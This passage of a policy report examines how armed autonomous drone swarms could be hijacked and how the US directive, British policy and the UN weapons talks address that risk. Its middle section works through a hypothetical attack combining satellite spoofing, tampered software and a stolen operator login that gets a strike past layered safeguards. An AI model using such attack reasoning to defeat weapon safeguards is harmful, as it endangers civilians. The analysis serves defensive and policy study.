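A lock also controls only whether a weapon may be used, while the problem with autonomous weapons is often what they hit. A drone with valid permission will pass the lock's checks even if its camera has been deceived. The lock also doesn't protect anything scarce, because someone who captures an ordinary warhead can already get explosives elsewhere, and the groups that O'Neill and colleagues worry about most can build drones without locks. Governments tightly controlled nuclear technology from the start, whereas private companies drive AI research, as the Federation of American Scientists (2026) notes.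 For the cheapest drones, armies will probably do better to lock the control station and issue permissions in batches.

### Attacking one's own system and keeping records

Testers who play the enemy can find weaknesses of every kind before a real enemy does. US policy, as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*, already requires realistic testing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for every nuclear-armed state to carry out new safety reviews that take account of AI, and similar reviews would suit large drone forces. But a test covers only one version of the software, and the next update can introduce a new flaw. A leaked test report would also give an enemy a list of weaknesses.

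Logs rarely stop an attack in progress, but investigators need them afterwards and must be able to trust that nobody has altered them. In Chepuri and Srivastava's design, each entry contains a short number calculated from the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, the number in the next one no longer matches. Wang and colleagues propose using AI to trace how an intruder moved from drone to drone. Neither method helps if the drone recorded false information.

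### Twenty drones and three attacks

In a hypothetical mission, 20 drones attack artillery hidden in a wood. The order, signed by two officers, permits strikes on artillery only, inside a box two kilometres on each side, for 40 minutes. A village lies three kilometres east of the wood. Each drone has its own key and measures its distance from its neighbours. A separate lock on each warhead opens only when the operator approves the strike.

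Nine minutes into the flight, a transmitter sends false satellite signals to three drones at the rear. Their calculated positions drift west, so their autopilots steer them east, towards the village. The false signals give all three drones almost the same position, although they are flying 60 metres apart. Because of this mismatch, the software stops using satellite navigation for those three and recalculates their positions from their distances to the other 17 drones.

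Two of the drones return to course. The third is too far away to measure enough distances, so it disarms itself and lands in a field, where the enemy may find it while its permission is still valid. If several transmitters had shifted all 20 drones together, the distances would have matched and the box would have moved with the swarm. Only a comparison with stored pictures of the ground, or an operator who noticed houses where there should have been trees, could have protected the village.

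In one scenario, someone at the depot alters a drone's software before launch, and the drone later reports a gun beside a farmhouse in the swarm's operating area. The message carries a valid signature. The swarm's agreement rules would let other drones outvote the report, but none is near enough to see the house. The operator's screen shows that the report comes from a single camera, so the operator sends two more drones to look. They find a tractor, and the operator refuses the strike.

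Drone 12's altered software might ignore the refusal, but the warhead's separate lock stays shut. The attacker has still kept two drones away from the real guns for several minutes. If the depot had loaded the same altered software onto all 20 drones, the other two would have confirmed the false gun.

An intruder now logs in with the operator's stolen credentials and tries to move the box over the village. That change needs a second signature, so the station rejects it and records the attempt. The intruder then approves drone 12's earlier proposal. Because the farmhouse is inside the box, drone 12 still labels the tractor as artillery, and the approval comes from a valid login, the lock opens and the drone hits the house.

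Every safeguard worked as its designers intended, but an attacker with both a corrupted drone and a stolen login got past them. Requiring a second person to approve each strike would have prevented the attack, but would have delayed every strike by several seconds. A lock that also required a signed confirmation from another drone would have prevented it too, but then a drone on its own could never attack. The mission ended when the real operator saw the explosion and recalled the other 18 drones. The intruder could also have ended the mission by recalling the drones, because the designers had let a single login send that command.

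### The safeguards compared

The ratings below are rough judgements. "Stops" means the safeguard usually blocks that kind of hijacking when it works as designed, and "limits" means it reduces the chance or the damage. "Detects" means it mainly helps afterwards, and a dash means it has little or no effect. The tests in the table involved related systems, because nobody has published a test of these safeguards against the hijacking of an armed swarm.

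| Safeguard | Deception | Takeover | Corruption | Capture | Misuse of access | Tested or only recommended | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed orders and missions | Limits | Stops | – | Limits | – | Tested with AI planners for civilian robots | Staff to manage keys |
| Two-person authorisation | – | Limits | – | – | Limits | Used for nuclear weapons, recommended for drones | Seconds to minutes, and a second person |
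| Limits on area, time and target type | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | Limits | Tested in drone trials, with some failures | Missed targets outside the limits |
| Safe behaviour on loss of link | Limits | – | – | Limits | – | Recommended for weapons | Lost missions under jamming |
| Remote recall or shutdown | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Used on test missiles, recommended for fielded weapons | Reliability, and a command to steal |
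| Permission that expires | – | Limits | – | Limits | Limits | Recommended | Missions that overrun |
| Human confirmation | Limits | – | Limits | – | – | Tested with people, mixed results | Seconds per strike, and a working link |
| Independent sensors | Stops | – | Limits | – | – | Tested, mostly in simulation | Weight, money and aborted strikes |
| Varied code | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | Recommended | More testing, and weapons that work together less well |
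| Tamper resistance and erasure | – | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | Used on nuclear weapons, recommended for drones | Money, accidental failures and lost evidence |
| Adversarial testing | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Tested on large weapons, where it found many flaws | Time and money before fielding |
| Tamper-evident logs | Detects | Detects | Detects | – | Detects | Recommended | Storage, and records lost in a crash |

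## What governments and treaties require

The most specific rules on securing autonomous weapons are national, probably because an army's own troops are the first to suffer if someone hijacks its weapons. International texts deal mainly with whether and how armies may use such weapons, and mention hijacking only briefly or not at all.

### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to consider what could happen if a weapon struck the wrong target or if unauthorised parties interfered with it. They must then give its hardware and software appropriate safety features, protection against tampering, and cybersecurity. The current text dates from January 2023, and Sari (2026) still cites it. The original 2012 version referred to losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties. "Interference" is broader because it also covers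 an enemy misleading a drone with a false position while its operator still has the controls.

The directive also requires testing against an enemy who adapts and uses realistic countermeasures. A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not pick new targets when it loses contact, a rule that resembles Scharre's "fail-safe" setting. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and must consider whether the design keeps the risk of losing control low. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

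The directive's requirement for "appropriate" protection is weak because it sets no minimum, such as how long a captured drone should be able to protect its keys. The required protection depends on the possible harm, so light protection may look appropriate for one small drone, which can do little damage. A thousand drones with the same flaw could do much more, and officials who judge the drones one at a time could accept too little protection.

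The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States paper for the UN talks, described the 2012 version as "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" whose targeting is directed by software.

### British policy and foreign parts

Britain has no equivalent directive specifically for autonomous weapons. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on artificial intelligence requires all its AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, and a 2024 directive, JSP 936, tells project teams how to meet such requirements. The British rules cover more than the American directive, including software that only advises a commander, but they are less specific about weapons.

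Other rules concern where a drone comes from. Since 2019 American law has barred the Pentagon from buying or operating Chinese-made drones. It also bars drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras or operating software, the parts that handle commands and data. Congress later extended the ban to Russia, Iran and North Korea. The law has exceptions for purposes such as training against enemy drones, and the defense secretary can grant waivers. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made drone models for sale in the United States, though it soon exempted some.

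These rules make it harder for a hostile government to compromise drones by ordering companies on its territory to tamper with their products. But origin is only a rough guide to security, because a drone built entirely in Ohio may still run open-source code with a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils.

### A principle agreed in 2019

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The members adopted the group's guiding principles in November 2019, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

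One of the eleven principles concerns hijacking directly. Under it, states that develop or acquire these weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and "data spoofing", and the risks of proliferation and of terrorists acquiring the weapons. The principle covers deception, takeover, corruption and capture, but doesn't mention insiders who misuse their access.

The principle is not binding, and a state can satisfy it by considering the risk and then doing nothing. It also applies only when a state develops or acquires a weapon, not during the years when the weapon is in storage and its software goes out of date.

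### What the December 2025 text left out

From 2024 the experts worked on a draft of possible rules, which the chair revised after each round. The 18 December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contains nothing on hacking, spoofing, physical security or acquisition by terrorists. This may be because the draft is about complying with the law of war, and its drafters saw hijacking as a separate technical problem. It is less likely that states objected to such wording, since they had all accepted it in 2019 and every army wants its own weapons secure.

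Some of its provisions would still limit a hijacker:

- States should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon can make by itself.
- They should be able to deactivate a weapon in time, or fit it with a mechanism that destroys or disables it. A timer would be enough to meet this requirement.
- A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly "without human intervention". This is aimed at software that keeps learning in the field. An intruder is human too, so the clause would be more useful if it specified an *authorised* human.

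The draft would also prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. A lawyer could argue that this already rules out a weapon that is easy to hijack, since nobody can anticipate what a hijacker will do with it. But Singapore's delegate said at a later session that lawyers assess a weapon by its normal, intended or expected use, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). On that view, a hijacking would usually fall outside the assessment. The argument for including it is stronger where interference is routine, because a commander who sends drones into an area full of false satellite signals should expect some of the drones to go astray.

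Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that some participants at an online consultation in January wanted to restore earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability. Traceability would help investigators tell a hijacking from a malfunction. One delegation wanted oversight of supply chains. Participants also objected to a clause that lets states keep a few prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair had taken it from the treaty on cluster munitions but left out that treaty's reporting requirements. Defenders need real weapons to study, but somebody could steal the ones they keep.

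### The last-minute deal in September

The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, issued a new version on 5 June 2026 and a draft final report in July. UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office, lists a further revision dated 3 September, the day before the experts adopted the report. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) welcomed the agreement of all 128 member states as a positive signal at a time of deep divisions.

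A week later, in den Bosch summarised the result for the members in a speech from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. He listed a description of the weapons, the law that applies to them, human judgement and control, accountability, and "a broad range of risk mitigation measures". He did not say whether those measures include security against hacking or theft. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, but did not say which. The 2019 principle still stands, because the experts' mandate was to build on their earlier conclusions.

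The December text included a limit on the number of attacks, but the chair's proposals for that final week's session dropped it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and several states asked for it to be restored. Such a limit would also cap the harm a hijacked weapon could do.

The experts also clarified which weapons the text describes. In den Bosch put on record that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September. This is sensible for security, because a hijacker could switch on a fully autonomous mode that a drone's owner never uses. But the text does not describe drones that can only be piloted remotely, although their command links may be easier to take over.

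### Geneva, 21 November 2026

The CCW's review conference, which meets every five years, ran from 16 to 21 November. It agreed that the experts should spend two more years "elaborating" an instrument on autonomous weapons, meaning working out its content, and report in 2028. The members did not commit to negotiating a treaty, and Jurist reports that they put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) also says that the rules could be legally binding or "optional".

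*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but accepted that it could also be seen less favourably. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin in 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

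For now, the decision adds no duty to protect weapons from hijackers, but it gives states two years in which they could restore and strengthen the 2019 wording.

### For and against a treaty

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the attempt to start negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 66 CCW members, just over half of the total, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Its broader count, of states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, had reached 98 by November.

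Supporters of common rules argue that the law of war was not written for software that chooses targets. Austria's delegate warned that without such rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Panama's delegate argued that human control is needed to establish who is legally responsible when a weapon breaks the law. Bangladesh's delegate objected that phrases such as "can limit" made essential safeguards optional. The same objection applies to the 2019 principle on hacking, which is entirely optional.

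Russia argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, that the weapons can reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide how to control its own. The United States prefers voluntary rules. In 2025 it argued that "human control" is not a legal requirement and that states understand the phrase differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead in March 2026, and that many delegations rejected this as too weak. Both reports come from a peace organisation that wants a ban.

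Part of the disagreement is practical. Singapore questioned a proposal that people should "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as a weapon operates. It pointed out that an air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too few for a person to intervene. In response to similar worries, the ICRC said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects, not necessarily the weapon itself, and that they can do this by setting limits beforehand.

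This dispute matters for hijacking because a rule that people must be able to intervene throughout an attack would require a working command link. The ICRC's version would allow a drone with no receiver, as long as there were tight limits on where and when it could operate and what it could attack. Each design has its own weaknesses, so a treaty that let armies choose between them would need security requirements for both.

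### What consensus does

The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico and NPR, reports that Russia used this rule to block formal negotiations all week, starting with an objection to the agenda on the first day. It also kept out observers, including the European Union. The other members continued informally. The United States asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Supporters of a treaty softened their demands in the last hours because they feared getting nothing.

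Consensus also shapes the text. In March, Belgium's delegation warned against a "consensus spree", in which delegations delete whatever anyone dislikes. Everyone can accept the remaining text partly because it requires little.

The usual alternative is to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Campaigning governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and most countries have joined the resulting treaties. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might stigmatise them, but it would not bind the countries with some of the largest programmes, whose fleets would be among the most tempting to hijack. States should find it easiest to reach consensus on security wording, and they could do so even if they never agree on a ban.

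### Can anyone check?

Agreeing on a duty is easier than finding out whether a state has met it.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires against hijacking | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Appropriate protection against tampering and interference | Pentagon reviewers and testers, Congress |
| US limits on foreign drones | The Pentagon and other agencies | No drones or key parts from listed countries | Auditors, from purchase records |
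| British AI policy | The Ministry of Defence | Demonstrably secure systems | The ministry itself |
| 2019 guiding principle | Nobody | States should consider the risk | Nobody |
| December 2025 text | Nobody, as a draft | Nothing direct | Each state investigates its own incidents |

Before the experts adopted their report, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in it should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. Turkey has a commercial reason for this position because it exports armed drones. There is also a good military reason, since a state that shared its code to prove that a weapon was secure would help its enemies find the flaws.

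Inspectors could try to work without seeing the code. They could check that a state has a testing programme, but this would not show whether its weapons are secure. They could attack a sample weapon in a closed laboratory, but if they succeeded, they would know how to hijack every weapon of that model. Few states would take that risk with inspectors from rival countries. A state could also deposit a digital fingerprint of the software it has tested, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. An inspector could later check whether the software in a fielded weapon has the same fingerprint. A match would prove only that the software was the same, not that it was secure, and the next update would change the number. The inspector would also have to read the software from the weapon, which its tamper protection is designed to prevent.

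Arms control has worked best with things inspectors can count, such as missiles and launchers. Security depends on software that can change overnight, so strict international verification looks unlikely.

Buyers are better placed than inspectors to enforce security, because an army can refuse to pay until a supplier opens its code, fixes the flaws and passes a test. In March, SIPRI and Canada's defence department held a briefing in Geneva on military purchasing as the stage at which states put such conditions into practice. Enforcement through purchasing depends on buyers writing security into contracts, which the Pentagon has not always done. Legislatures can add some pressure. American law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, so it can't drop the directive's security provisions without Congress being told.

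### Would a ban reduce hijacking?

A ban that led the main military powers to give up autonomous weapons would leave attackers with fewer weapons to capture and fewer proven designs to copy. It would help most against attacks on a whole fleet, because there would be no large fleets with a shared flaw.

The argument against a ban is that it would disarm only those who obey it. No treaty will stop armed groups from building simple autonomous drones from civilian parts, as O'Neill and colleagues expect them to do. If Russia and the United States did not join, many of the fleets that attackers would most want to hijack would remain. Armies that complied would probably switch to remotely piloted drones, which depend more on command links. However, piloting each drone separately would make it harder to misdirect many at once.

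The December text proposed in Geneva would prohibit only autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, and would regulate the rest. Armies would keep most of the weapons they are now developing, so the effect on hijacking would depend more on whether the rules for permitted weapons include security requirements than on the prohibition.
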